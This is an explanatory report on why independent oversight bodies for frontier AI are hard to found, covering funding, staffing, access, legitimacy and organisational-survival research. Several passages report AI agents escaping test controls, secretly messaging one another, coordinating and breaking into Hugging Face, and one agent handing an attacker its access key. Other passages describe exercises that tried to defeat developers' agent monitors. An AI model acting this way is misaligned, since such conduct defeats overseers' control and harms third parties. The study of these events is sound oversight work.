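# Barriers to Founding Independent Oversight Bodies for Frontier AI

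## What an outside oversight body needs, and which ones exist

Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, train the most capable AI models. They test their own models and largely decide when a model is safe enough to release. In the past few years, nonprofits, university groups and new companies have set out to check that work from outside. The field is still small. Andrew Freedman, whose nonprofit Fathom campaigns for independent checks on AI companies, estimates in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that it has a few dozen organisations worldwide.

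Setting up one of these organisations takes few resources. *Announcing Apollo Research* (Hobbhahn, beren and colleagues, 30 May 2023) introduced a group that would test AI models for deception. The group had some starter funding but no legal existence of its own, so Rethink Priorities, an established nonprofit, acted as its fiscal sponsor, receiving money and handling formalities on its behalf. The founders wrote that they had not yet decided what kind of entity to become. A year later, according to Apollo Research's *About Apollo*, they were testing OpenAI's o1 model before its public release.

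A few capable people can start an organisation and, if a developer likes their work, get access to its models. But founding an organisation does not entitle them to that access or oblige the developer to act on what they find. No outside actor (a person or organisation that is neither a frontier developer nor a government) has clearly built an institution that frontier AI developers have to answer to.

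### Evaluation, audit and oversight

An evaluation tests what an AI model can do or tends to do, or how well its safeguards work. Researchers typically give the model questions or staged situations and study its responses. The results hold for the conditions of the test, but it is uncertain how far they apply beyond them. Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research told NPR that it is very hard to make such results informative about other settings.

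An audit uses non-public information to check a developer's claims and commitments against a stated standard. If a company states that its model will not help anyone build a biological weapon, an evaluator tries to get that help from the model. An auditor would also check whether the safeguards tested were the ones released, who approved the release, and whether that person had seen any bad results. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) therefore propose giving auditors access to training processes, records of how the company allocates its computing power, governance documents and interviews with staff. They grade audits on four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the company supplies, while at the highest, the auditor can rule out material deception by the company. In January 2026, they judged that the best existing practice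 reached the first level and that the top two were not yet feasible.

An oversight body checks developers regularly, and its findings have consequences for them, such as a postponed release or a withdrawn licence. An organisation whose findings have no such consequences is not an oversight body, even if it has run excellent evaluations for years.

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a prominent third-party evaluator, tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude in early pilots that some people mistook for audits. In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR wrote that they were not audits. A non-disclosure agreement covered the work, so METR had neither the right nor the duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it had found. Nobody had formally agreed that the results would bear on the decision to release. The testers also had too little access. They could not fine-tune GPT-4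 (train it further on particular tasks to bring out abilities that ordinary prompting might miss), and they never had the version that OpenAI released, which was better at solving problems than the ones they tested. OpenAI acknowledged that a reliable judgement would need both fine-tuning and access to the released version.

Only the complaint about access concerns the quality of the testing. Even with full access and perfect tests, METR would have had no right to publish and no say over the release.

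METR's work has changed a good deal since the GPT-4 pilot. METR now says it works to find out whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents, meaning systems that carry out long computer tasks on their own. METR's *Updates* for 2026 include pre-release evaluations of models from OpenAI and Anthropic, published reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, and two three-week exercises in which staff tried to defeat the systems those companies use to monitor their own agents. Reviewing a developer's risk report is much closer to an audit than the GPT-4 pilot was, because the reviewer checks stated claims and the public can read the verdict. It falls short of oversight as long as the developer can decide whether to give the reviewer access, and NPR reported in autumn 2026 that no law required developers to submit to outside evaluation.

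### The main outside bodies in late 2026

METR began as ARC Evals, a team Beth Barnes started inside the Alignment Research Center, a research nonprofit. It became a separate nonprofit in December 2023. It is funded mainly by donations and takes no money from AI companies, though it uses large amounts of free computing on their models.

Apollo Research, which Marius Hobbhahn and his colleagues announced in 2023, studies what it calls scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues aims that its developers did not intend. In January 2026 it left its fiscal sponsor and became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter commits it to a public purpose (Apollo Research, 2026).

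Transluce is a nonprofit laboratory that builds tools for analysing how AI models behave. It launched in October 2024, according to its chief executive's conference biography, SCAI's *Jacob Steinhardt*. Steinhardt, who also teaches at Berkeley, founded it with Sarah Schwettmann, the chief scientist, according to the pair's appeal for donations, Transluce's *Fund Scalable Democratic Oversight of AI*.

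Redwood Research, which Buck Shlegeris and others founded in 2021, is a nonprofit concerned with the risk that people lose control of AI systems. It mainly does research, but its staff have joined METR staff on investigations inside OpenAI.

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) is a nonprofit think tank that Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, co-founded in 2025 and launched publicly in January 2026. It aims to make third-party audits of frontier developers universal. Brundage writes in *The Launch of AVERI* that AVERI is not really trying to be the auditor, apart from some pilot projects.

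The AI Evaluator Forum is a network of such organisations. Transluce founded and chairs it, and AVERI was a founding member. The forum develops standards. The first, AEF-1, sets minimum conditions for an independent evaluation and comes with a checklist. Transluce's *Governance* dates it to 4 December 2025.

These organisations are young, and several of them share projects, members or staff time. This overlap helps them agree on standards quickly, but it also means that the count of a few dozen organisations overstates the number of separate overseers.

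### How the matter reached the public in 2026

Outside evaluation was mostly a concern of specialists until the summer of 2026, when some of OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for others. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), during internal tests of hacking ability in July, AI agents got past the controls that should have kept them off the internet. They compromised part of OpenAI's research infrastructure before reaching Hugging Face. The agents had found ways to leave one another messages, and they shared discoveries and divided up the work. No human had directed them to attack anyone. OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot" for itself and for the world.

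For oversight, the order in which people found out about the attack matters as much as the attack itself. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own models were responsible. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, its staff connected the activity to Hugging Face a day later, and the company announced its involvement on 21 July. An internal team had noticed an agent with forbidden internet access in late May, but the managers who dealt with a related outage in early July did not understand what was happening.

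A week after OpenAI's announcement, METR published a list of questions that an outside investigation of such an incident should answer, along with the access it might require. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe the investigation that followed, in which two METR employees and Redwood's chief scientist worked on OpenAI's premises over a total of six days. Their report came out on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own. They write that, apart from the removals they note, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. The investigation was a real advance on the GPT-4 pilot, but it was brief, came after the damage, and dealt with the agents' behaviour and reasoning rather than the company's conduct as a whole.

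On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay proposing a plan for the industry in which outside evaluators are central. Amodei (2026) argued that developers should slow the rate at which they improve their models so that safety work could keep up, because AI was increasingly speeding up AI development and because a swarm of agents like OpenAI's, but more capable, might have done catastrophic damage. The plan has three steps. The second calls for coordination among companies in democratic countries, and the third for coordination among governments worldwide.

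The first step is embedded evaluators, third parties who work inside a developer with continuing access much like an employee's. This access lets them check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom bank regulators sometimes place inside banks, and he named METR as a possible evaluator. This step comes first because the others depend on it. Rivals have little reason to believe a company's promise to slow down if nobody independent can look at what it is training. Anthropic committed to the arrangement without waiting for competitors, and Amodei asked governments to require it of them.

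The idea spread fast. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company would do the same (Outlook India, *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*). On 18 September the AI Evaluator Forum published an open letter on minimum conditions for embedding, with more than 200 signatures. Leading developers then promised in a White House accord to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. By November OpenAI had a pilot under way with Apollo, and Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wrote that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators and proposed writing the practice into law.

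All this gave outside evaluators a larger job than they had ever had. Five days after Amodei's essay, Krywko pointed out in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that no standard yet existed for what a rigorous audit of a frontier developer involves. The comparison with bank supervisors is also weaker than it looks, because a supervisor's authority comes from the state, while an embedded evaluator's comes, for now, from a contract with the company.

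### Resources, access and legitimacy

To become an oversight body, an evaluator first needs money and people who understand the systems well enough to find what the developer missed. The need for resources led Apollo Research to change its legal form. It explained that demand for its evaluations was growing and that it would struggle to meet that demand at scale as a nonprofit. It raised money from investors and set up a team to build commercial safety products, intended first for companies at the frontier of AI agents. That may well be a sensible way to grow, but it also means that an evaluator could come to depend on sales to the companies whose models it tests.

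Access covers what an evaluator may see, use and ask, and for how long. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to evaluate the company's Astra model before release. Under AEF-1, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio reduced the scope of its work and, NPR reported, got four days. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a nonprofit (and sits on Apollo's board), said the rush happened because the companies have all the bargaining power. More staff would have helped SecureBio do more in those four days, but would not have given it more time with the model.

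The third need is legitimacy, which is acceptance by developers, governments and the public that a body is entitled and competent to judge. In mid-September Anthropic announced an embedded evaluation partnership with Accenture, a consulting firm with ample money and staff. The deal gave Accenture's evaluators employee-like access. But another part of the firm already had a business arrangement with Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools to companies, and according to NPR neither firm addressed the possible conflict of interest in its press release. Outsiders cannot tell whether that tie will soften a finding, and the doubt alone makes a favourable verdict less credible.

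Meeting one of these needs can make another harder to meet. The people best able to examine a frontier model have often worked at the companies that build them or have friends there. Robin Bloomfield, a veteran of nuclear safety assessment, told NPR that such expertise probably means that careers have crossed. Long access also brings familiarity with a developer's staff, which can make independence harder to maintain. Refusing the developers' money protects a body's reputation but leaves less funding available to it.

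Several kinds of evidence can help show which need is the real obstacle. Theory and survival studies of new organisations show how often young organisations fail and why, though few of those organisations needed permission to see what they were inspecting. Accounts and hiring records can show whether money or people run short first, but they miss the groups that never got started. The best source on access is evaluators' own reports, which often record what the evaluators asked for and did not get, but evaluators usually hope to be let in again, which may make them less candid. Reviews of conflicts of interest can establish that a tie exists, but not that it changed a judgement. Showing that requires experiments that vary who chooses or pays the auditor and test whether the findings change, along with an argument that the results apply to AI. Laws, bills and agreements show what a developer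 has to do on paper. Comparisons with bodies founded by governments, companies and other industries show what it took for an inspector to acquire real power, but the inspectorates people study tend to be the ones that lasted.

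## Why new institutions struggle: theory and survival studies

Young organisations tend to fail more often than old ones. The sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe called this the liability of newness in 1965, and other researchers have since looked for it among newspapers, breweries, trade unions, restaurants and day-care centres. Although none of these organisations had to inspect others, their histories are useful for thinking about AI oversight because they show how much trouble a new body can expect even before it asks a powerful company for access to its records.

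### Untried roles, no record, no ties

*Theory and Research in Organizational Ecology* (Singh and Lumsden, 1990) explains that Stinchcombe's reasons why new organisations struggle are partly internal and partly external. Inside a new organisation, people have to work out jobs that nobody has held there before while learning to work with one another. *“The liability of newness” revisited* (Yang and Aldrich, 2017) points out that they often start as strangers and have to find money and equipment in a hurry. Outside, the organisation competes with older ones whose clients already know them, and it has no track record and few ties to the people who hold what it needs.

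The embedded evaluator is a clear example of an untried role, because hardly anyone had done the job before autumn 2026. Someone starting now has few predecessors to ask how worrying a result must be to justify raising an alarm.

The evaluators' organisations are also of a new kind. According to *Social Structure & Organizations*, from the podcast Talking About Organizations, Stinchcombe's claim was about new forms of organisation. A body that audits frontier AI developers should therefore suffer more from the liability of newness than a new bakery, whose work everybody already understands. Stinchcombe's definition of an organisation, in *Social structure and organizations* (2000, a reprint of the 1965 essay), excludes arrangements that people improvise for a short-run purpose, such as a campaign committee for one candidate. By that test, the three people who investigated OpenAI's agents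 after the Hugging Face attack were not an organisation, though METR and Redwood, which sent them, are. An oversight body has to keep doing such work in years when nothing has gone wrong.

Michael Hannan and John Freeman, who pioneered the study of organisations as populations, offered a related explanation in 1984, which Singh and Lumsden summarise. They argued that modern societies favour organisations that perform reliably and can account for their actions. Both abilities depend on routines, which take time to build. Settled routines also create inertia because they are hard to change. This inertia is manageable for auditors of company accounts but harder for AI evaluators, who need to be consistent enough for people to trust a comparison between two models, even though models change so fast that a fixed set of tests soon becomes uninformative.

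### How the risk of failure changes with age

Yang and Aldrich tested the liability of newness on American businesses at the earliest stage a survey could detect. In 2005, interviewers screened 31,845 adults to find people trying to start a business, then interviewed these founders every year until 2011. Yang and Aldrich analysed 1,030 of the ventures and estimated that a surviving venture's risk of closing in a given month fell from about 3.1% at the start to about 1.5% by the fortieth month. Roughly half the ventures closed during the study.

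In 1990 Brüderl and Schüssler found a different pattern among firms on the register of Munich's Chamber of Commerce. Few firms closed in their first months. The risk of closing then rose to a peak before beginning a long decline. Researchers called this a liability of adolescence. They attributed it to a honeymoon period in which a new firm lives on its starting money and goodwill, so even a hopeless firm takes a while to close.

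Yang and Aldrich doubt that new firms get a honeymoon period, since the risk of failure in their own sample fell from the beginning. They note that nearly all earlier studies relied on public registers, which firms enter only after lasting a while, so the earliest failures were never in the data. HistPhil (2022) raises the same problem in research on nonprofits. If founding is defined as reaching some administrative milestone, groups that never reach it are left out. A study based on a register could easily have missed Apollo Research's early life under a fiscal sponsor, and would certainly have missed a similar group that gave up after six months.

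It is still unsettled whether grant-funded organisations have a honeymoon period of low closure risk. A business may close in its third month because the founder's savings have run out, but a nonprofit with a two-year grant can carry on for two years whether or not anyone wants its work. The honeymoon may therefore be real for such nonprofits, even if it was partly an artefact in the Munich data.

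The failure rate can also fall with age even if no organisation becomes safer, because those that were weak from the start close early and leave a sturdier group behind. Singh and Lumsden take this objection seriously, but they report that Hannan allowed for such hidden differences and still found that the risk fell with age. Size complicates the picture too, since most new organisations are small, and small ones have trouble raising capital and offering staff a secure career. An AI evaluator with a few dozen employees might struggle because it is new or because it is small, and the difference matters because a large grant can change only its size.

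In Yang and Aldrich's sample, what founders did after starting mattered more for survival than what they started with. Ventures lasted longer when founders raised more money, built routines and got outsiders to recognise the venture as a separate entity, for example by registering with a government agency or joining a trade association. The pattern held after Yang and Aldrich controlled for revenue, though some of it may reflect reverse causation, since founders whose business is going well have more reason to register it. AI evaluators have taken similar steps. METR and Apollo have both left the organisations that first housed them, and the AI Evaluator Forum does some of the work of a trade association.

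### Outside endorsement: the Toronto studies

New organisations may suffer from both internal confusion and a lack of outside support. Singh, Tucker and House (1986), in *Organizational Legitimacy and the Liability of Newness*, compared how much damage each does among voluntary social service organisations in Toronto. Tucker, Singh and Meinhard (1990), in *Organizational Form, Population Dynamics, and Institutional Change*, counted 451 such organisations that started up in the metropolitan area between 1970 and 1982.

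Singh and colleagues found lower death rates among the organisations that had signs of outside acceptance, such as a listing in the community directory, a charity registration number or a larger board at founding. Most internal changes made no difference, except that organisations were less likely to die after a change of chief executive. They concluded that lack of institutional support is one important reason why young organisations fail.

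However, the listings and charity numbers were not assigned at random. An organisation close to collapse is unlikely to finish the paperwork for charitable status, so some of the apparent benefit may arise because sounder organisations are more likely to apply.

Baum and Oliver (1991) studied child care organisations in Metropolitan Toronto from 1971 to 1987 and found that those with ties to established institutions were more likely to survive. The advantage grew as competition increased, and it varied with the kind of organisation and how much standing the tie had with others. This last result is the most interesting for AI evaluators because it implies that collecting partners is not enough. Townsend and colleagues (2008), drawing on this literature, write that such links matter most for new organisations, especially where the technology or the form of organisation is new. Both are new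 in frontier AI evaluation.

Research on organizational legitimacy relies a good deal on Singh and colleagues' study of social services in one Canadian city. *Organizational Legitimacy* (Deephouse, Bundy and colleagues, 2016), a review of the field that Suchman co-wrote, cites only two studies for the statement that legitimacy affects performance and survival, and this is one of them.

The Toronto results also don't account for a difference between day-care centres and inspectors. Parents want day care, and a charity number or a respected partner reassures them that they can use a centre. An evaluator produces findings for the public but needs the developer to give it access. The most readily available endorsement is often the developer's own, such as an acknowledgement when it releases a model. That may well impress donors and recruits, but the developer can stop giving it.

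### Acceptance by whom, and on what grounds

*Managing Legitimacy* (Suchman, 1995) distinguishes three reasons people accept an organisation: they benefit from it (pragmatic legitimacy), they think it does right (moral legitimacy), or they find it so easy to understand that they take it for granted (cognitive legitimacy).

Developers have pragmatic reasons to accept an evaluator. It may find a dangerous flaw before customers do, and a favorable outside evaluation is more credible than the company's own. This acceptance can give an evaluator access quickly, but it is most likely to weaken when the evaluator finds something that would delay a profitable release.

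An oversight body has moral legitimacy when people judge that someone independent ought to check such powerful systems and that this body does so fairly. This matters most to the public and to legislators. Being useful to developers does not give a body this legitimacy and can even count against it, as with Accenture, which has a business promoting Anthropic's tools and also evaluates the company.

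An organisation has cognitive legitimacy when people take its existence for granted, as restaurants do with health inspectors. AI evaluators have little of it. Reinecke, Bommel and colleagues describe it as resting on unspoken assumptions that people use to place an organisation in a category they already know. No such category exists yet for bodies like METR, so people use a similar one, as they did when they mistook METR's early pilots for audits. Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors gives embedded evaluators a familiar category, but may lead people to assume they have a supervisor's powers.

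Other people judge whether an evaluator is legitimate, so it cannot secure legitimacy by insisting on its own integrity. According to *The Double-Edge of Organizational Legitimation*, organisations that pursue legitimacy too hard can end up looking manipulative. Publishing the terms of its contract with a developer, including any right the developer has to remove material before publication, would probably help an evaluator more than another statement about its independence.

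### Dependence on the company under inspection

*The External Control of Organizations* (1978), by Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik, gives the standard account of why organisations yield to outsiders. Their theory, resource dependence, starts from the fact that no organisation produces everything it needs, so whoever holds a resource it needs gains influence over it. That influence is greatest when the organisation cannot work without the resource, the holder is free to decide who gets it, and the organisation cannot get it elsewhere.

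By these standards, an evaluator depends more on an AI company for access than on any one donor for money. Donors can be demanding, but an evaluator that loses one can look for another. Only OpenAI can provide access to an unreleased OpenAI model, and it is free to refuse. An evaluator without access has little to evaluate. METR's refusal of AI companies' money removes its financial dependence on them, but it still depends on them for access. Pooled funding, in which a neutral party collects money from many sources and pays the auditors, has the same limitation.

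An example with invented numbers shows how dependence on access could affect what an evaluator writes. Suppose each engagement is worth *v* to the evaluator in money, knowledge and reputation combined. The developer invites the evaluator back with probability 0.9 after a mild report and 0.5 after a harsh one. If the developer doesn't, the relationship ends permanently. For simplicity, later engagements count as much as earlier ones.

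Let *V* be the expected value of all future engagements just after a mild report, assuming that all later reports are mild too. With probability 0.9 there is another engagement, which brings *v* and then puts the evaluator back where it was, expecting *V* again. So

*V* = 0.9(*v* + *V*), which gives *V* = 9*v*.

If the evaluator writes one harsh report and only mild ones afterwards, it can expect

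0.5(*v* + 9*v*) = 5*v*.

The harsh report has lost the evaluator 4*v*, or four future engagements' worth of work. An evaluator whose reports are always harsh does even worse and can expect only *v*.

A legal right of entry makes the two probabilities equal. If both are 0.9, the evaluator expects 9*v* whatever it writes, so the loss disappears. But the right has to belong to the evaluator. If the law only required a developer to admit an evaluator of its choice, the developer could still pick a mild one.

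The effect can occur even if every evaluator reports sincerely. If 100 evaluators always write mild reports and 100 always write harsh ones, about 59 of the mild ones and about 3 of the harsh ones are still working after five rounds of invitations. A newcomer would then find almost only mild evaluators.

The real penalty may be smaller. A harsh report can attract donors, recruits and public trust, and if those are worth more than 4*v*, the evaluator has an incentive to publish one. Dropping a critic may also embarrass a developer, especially one that has publicly promised to admit evaluators. Having more clients also reduces the penalty. An evaluator with one client loses 44% of its expected future work after a harsh report, compared with 11% if it has four clients and only the criticised one reacts. But there are few frontier developers to spread the risk over, and the others may read the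 report and react too. These calculations don't show how people behave under such incentives, which experiments on auditor pay can test.

### Why private regulators multiply

Despite all this, people keep founding private bodies to regulate companies. Kenneth Abbott, Jessica Green and Robert Keohane tried to explain why in *Organizational Ecology and Institutional Change in Global Governance* (2016). They studied private transnational regulatory organisations, which businesses, charities and others set up to write standards of conduct and monitor compliance across borders. A well-known example is the Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies forests and wood products.

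Such bodies barely existed in 1985. *Organizational Ecology and Organizational Diversity in Global Governance*, a manuscript version of the article, cites several counts of transnational climate initiatives, most of them between 60 and 75. Nearly all of these initiatives began after 2000, and many are private. Meanwhile, the formation of intergovernmental organisations fell by about 20% in the early years of the century.

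The main explanation is that private bodies are easier to found than intergovernmental ones. A few people can set up a private regulator quickly and cheaply, with little or no supervision, whereas governments have to agree on a mandate, voting rules, staff and money. The parties to the Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty, voted in 2001 to create a fund for adaptation to climate change, spent years negotiating who would sit on its board, and approved its first project in 2010. Existing intergovernmental bodies also tend to cover their whole field, which leaves little room for new ones, while private founders can look for a gap. *The organizational ecology of global governance* (2021) puts more weight on disagreement between states, which blocks public bodies that might otherwise have regulated.

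Abbott and colleagues describe most private regulators as quick to appear but fragile, because each takes little investment to set up. A regulator's authority comes largely from the companies it seeks to regulate, which have to agree to accept its rules. A regulator that works hard to win their agreement may lose standing with the wider public. Where several regulators compete for the same companies, uncertainty about the rules can let companies avoid the effort of complying.

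Some private bodies succeed because buyers supply the pressure that the bodies themselves lack. The International Organization for Standardization publishes voluntary standards that many producers in practice have to follow, because they would otherwise be shut out of certain markets. In forestry, the British government used private certificates in deciding what to buy. When it judged that the Programme for the Endorsement of Forest Certification, a business-backed rival to the Forest Stewardship Council, was not transparent enough, the programme had to change how it governed itself. A government could put similar pressure behind AI auditors, without giving them new legal powers, by buying AI systems only from developers with a satisfactory outside audit.

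Abbott and colleagues present their climate evidence as a "plausibility probe". They chose a field where their explanation was most likely to fit, so the fit supports it less strongly than a fit in an unpromising field would. They also aim to explain how many regulators exist and whether they last, not how far companies change their conduct.

### Predictions for AI oversight bodies

If these theories are right, the number of AI evaluators should keep rising, particularly after public shocks such as the Hugging Face attack, which turn vague unease into a demand for someone to act. Growth should help everyone in the field at first. Hannan argued that a new form of organisation becomes more acceptable as it becomes more common, until competition for resources outweighs the benefit. Singh and Lumsden judge the evidence for this strong, with exceptions such as early American telephone companies,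 which seem to have competed from the start. Lynne Zucker objected that researchers had inferred legitimacy from the number of organisations without observing it. AI evaluators could start competing early, since they rely on the same few developers for access.

Closures should be most common among small bodies without strong institutional ties. If the honeymoon account is right, they should cluster around the end of first grants. Recognition by a government or another respected institution should predict survival better than internal reorganisation. Evaluators that depend on developers' goodwill should, over time, either write milder reports or get fewer invitations. The clearest evidence against that last prediction would be developers repeatedly inviting evaluators back, on equal or better terms, after those evaluators had published harsh reports on them.

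The survival studies measure whether an organisation stays open, so none of them supports the hope that an evaluator will gain power just by lasting. An evaluator that lasted twenty years because no developer objected to its reports would count as a success in all of them. Some real successes would count as failures, for instance if a government took over an evaluator's staff and methods and the original body closed. Founding dates are also uncertain for groups that began as a team inside another organisation, as METR did, and researchers would have to decide whether Apollo's conversion into a company ended one organisation or changed an existing one.

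The field is also too small and too young for these methods. Yang and Aldrich had data on about 500 closures. AI evaluation has only a few dozen organisations, and they overlap, so they are not independent cases. They are also exposed to the same events, such as the Hugging Face attack and the White House accord. If three of them closed next year, a researcher could not tell from the numbers whether youth, small size, the end of a grant or an unwelcome report caused the closures.

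## Money and staff: what financial and hiring records show

METR was seeking donations in late 2025, and according to its *Progress Report* (2025), each of its three main lines of work could make good use of about $5 million in 2026. By mid-August 2026 it had commitments of around $71 million, all raised in the previous six months.

METR was much smaller in 2024, the year of its most recent tax filing. It took in $13.6 million that year, nearly all of it donations, and spent $8.2 million, according to ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*. The remaining $5.4 million equalled its net assets, so it must have started the year with no reserve. That surplus would have paid for about eight more months at the same spending rate. The $71 million is harder to convert to a yearly figure because donors may pay a commitment over several years.

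AVERI launched in January 2026 with a little over half the money it wanted, as Kahn reported in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). Its full budget is about $464,000 per employee per year, including all costs, though AVERI does little auditing itself. Vals AI, a for-profit company that tests how well models do the work of lawyers, bankers and other professionals, raised far more. Krishnan's *Series A* (2026) announced an investment that valued the company at $400 million. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports how much Vals AI's staff has grown. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that measures AI progress and builds tests for it, lists every donation of $70,000 or more in *Funders*. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* summarises a Business Insider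 report that gives METR's headcount in the summer of 2026.

| Organisation | Money | Staff | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | $13.6 million in contributions, $8.2 million spent | — | 2024 | ProPublica |
| METR | About $71 million in commitments over six months | About 35 in summer, under 50 in October | 2026 | METR; Business Standard; CNBC |
| AVERI | $7.5 million raised towards $13 million for two years | 14 budgeted | January 2026 | Kahn |
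| Vals AI | $40 million investment | From 8 to about 30 during the year | August to October 2026 | Krishnan; CNBC |
| Epoch AI | $47.8 million from one funder, $2.2 million from other listed donors | — | June 2022 to October 2026 | Epoch AI |
| A leading frontier developer | Tens of billions of dollars raised | Thousands | October 2026 | CNBC |

Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, put the capital spending of top AI companies at $19 billion to $100 billion each. METR's $71 million is less than 0.4% of the lowest figure. The number of staff available per developer is a better guide than this ratio, because an auditor doesn't have to match its client in size. METR's *Why donate?* describes a pilot risk assessment in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. Split among those four developers, METR's 35 employees come to fewer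 than nine each, including the people who run the office. If METR embedded five people in each company, it would have 15 left for everything else.

### Why money has not filled the posts

Beth Barnes, METR's chief executive, told Business Insider that the organisation was short of talent rather than money. METR's job postings offered up to $503,000 a year. In 2024 none of the employees named in its tax filing received more than about $275,000, even counting pay from a related organisation. On its *Careers* page, METR now promises base salaries competitive with those at top AI labs.

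Developers can offer shares on top of salary, which a nonprofit like METR cannot. METR's president, Chris Painter, said its pay was similar to theirs but came without stock, according to a Chinese account of the Business Insider report, 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026). Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer offers a researcher $500,000 in salary and another $500,000 a year in shares. To match the shares in cash for 35 people, METR would need an extra $17.5 million a year, more than twice what it spent in 2024. Vals AI and Apollo, which is now a company, can offer shares, but this gives their staff a personal stake in sales.

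Developers also compete fiercely with one another for staff. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reported that in a single month Google lost Noam Shazeer to OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic. Thinking Machines, a well-funded AI start-up, lost four co-founders within a year. Since companies with that much money lose people, a large grant is unlikely to be enough for METR to keep its staff.

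*Why eval startups fail* (Liao, 2025) argues that evaluation loses people to model training for reasons beyond any one salary offer. Good evaluation and post-training, the later stage of training that makes a raw model useful, both require high-quality data, so someone who can do the first can usually do the second. An evaluation earns at most what a client will pay, while a well-trained model can earn hundreds of millions of dollars or more. Work on models is also more prestigious and gives researchers more influence over what gets built. Liao cites three researchers who left jobs evaluating AI agents at Epoch AI to start a company that builds tools for training agents.

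Liao also thought evaluation start-ups would struggle to find customers, because anyone technical enough to want a detailed evaluation could run one. That argument looks weaker now that Krishnan has reported that Vals AI's revenue had already grown to eight times its 2025 total, though he gave no dollar figure. Liao exempted safety evaluation from his claim that no evaluation start-up had succeeded, but his point about staff still applies to safety evaluators, since they recruit from the same pool of people.

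Some people do move from developers to oversight bodies. Barnes and Brundage both came from OpenAI, and METR recruited the economist Tom Cunningham from there in 2025. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers signed a letter warning that AI might be advancing faster than people could control it, 金融界 reported. If one in twenty of them joined METR, its staff would nearly triple, but signing a letter is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up shares. Painter thinks more employees might come if there were an established system of regulation. He has an interest in saying so, but people would plausibly give up more to join a recognised inspectorate than a nonprofit whose future role is unclear. If so, oversight bodies are short of staff partly because they have too little authority.

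When evaluators hire from one another, the total number of outside experts stays the same. For example, METR now lists Ryan Greenblatt among its technical staff. He was Redwood's chief scientist when he took part in the August investigation of OpenAI's agents.

It is unclear how much of METR's difficulty hiring comes from its own standards. Vals AI found more than 20 people in under a year, so some kinds of evaluator are available. METR's candidates may face a coding test, a take-home task, several interviews and a work trial of about two days. This selectivity slows hiring, but METR has good reason for it, because it needs people who can find weaknesses in systems that a developer's own engineers built. Outsiders would need the numbers of vacancies, applicants and refused offers to tell whether METR finds too few good candidates or loses them to better offers.

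Brundage told Kahn that a team could combine people from an audit firm, a company that tests computer security, an AI safety nonprofit and perhaps a university, so that no one person would have to know everything. This would let the rarest specialists work on more audits, but each team would still need at least one of them.

Barnes would like METR's team to be many times larger, but if METR found the people, money would soon become a problem again. At the top advertised salary, $71 million would pay 100 people for about 17 months, with nothing left for computing, security or rent.

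### Computing, security and contracts

Testing AI models has become expensive, mainly because evaluators now test agents on long tasks. According to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares agents on common tests, spent about $40,000 to run nine models through nine tests once. One attempt doesn't show how reliable an agent is. On a test of customer-service tasks, an agent's success rate could fall from 60% on a single try to 25% when it had to succeed eight times out of eight. Repeating the whole leaderboard eight times would cost about $320,000. Researchers can run older question-and-answer tests with a hundredth of the computing and still rank the models in nearly the same order, but the best known methods for agent tests cut the cost only by a factor of two to three and a half.

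For METR, $320,000 is less than half a percent of its new commitments, but it may be more than the entire budget of a university group or a two-person nonprofit. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* reports that METR also avoids much of the cost because AI companies give it free computing credits in exchange for help with testing their models, whereas a newcomer with no such relationship pays the listed price.

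A theft in March 2026 suggests how much free computing METR uses. METR (2026) explained that a researcher had been running AI agents on a personal cloud server, behind a login page. The software, which an AI had written, contained a flaw that silently switched the login off. An attacker found the server and asked one of the agents for its access key, which the agent provided. The key gave access only to public models, but over three weeks the attacker used credits worth about $600,000. METR's staff did not notice because they were used to heavy traffic and strange error messages, and since the credits were free, no bill or spending limit alerted them.

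The second incident came closer to the material that developers most want to protect. In May METR learned that hackers were targeting it, apparently for money and perhaps to access frontier models. Its public website also had a fault at the time that could expose unpublished results, including some private-model results that staff had put in the wrong database. An outside security researcher found and reported the fault. METR believes the hackers never exploited it, but turned off nearly all its public services while it investigated. It then hired a security lead, planned to hire a full-time security engineer and bought more help from its consultants.

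METR had already taken considerable precautions. In February it described giving each unreleased model an animal codename, keeping a secret copy of its code for each evaluation, and rehearsing with new staff how to deflect awkward questions (METR, 2026). Outside experts test its security at least once a year. The incidents show that developers have reason to demand such measures, because a break-in at an evaluator can expose their unreleased models. But many of these costs are about the same for a small organisation as for a large one. Two security specialists are a minor expense for an organisation with 35 staff, but they would make up two-fifths of the payroll in one with five.

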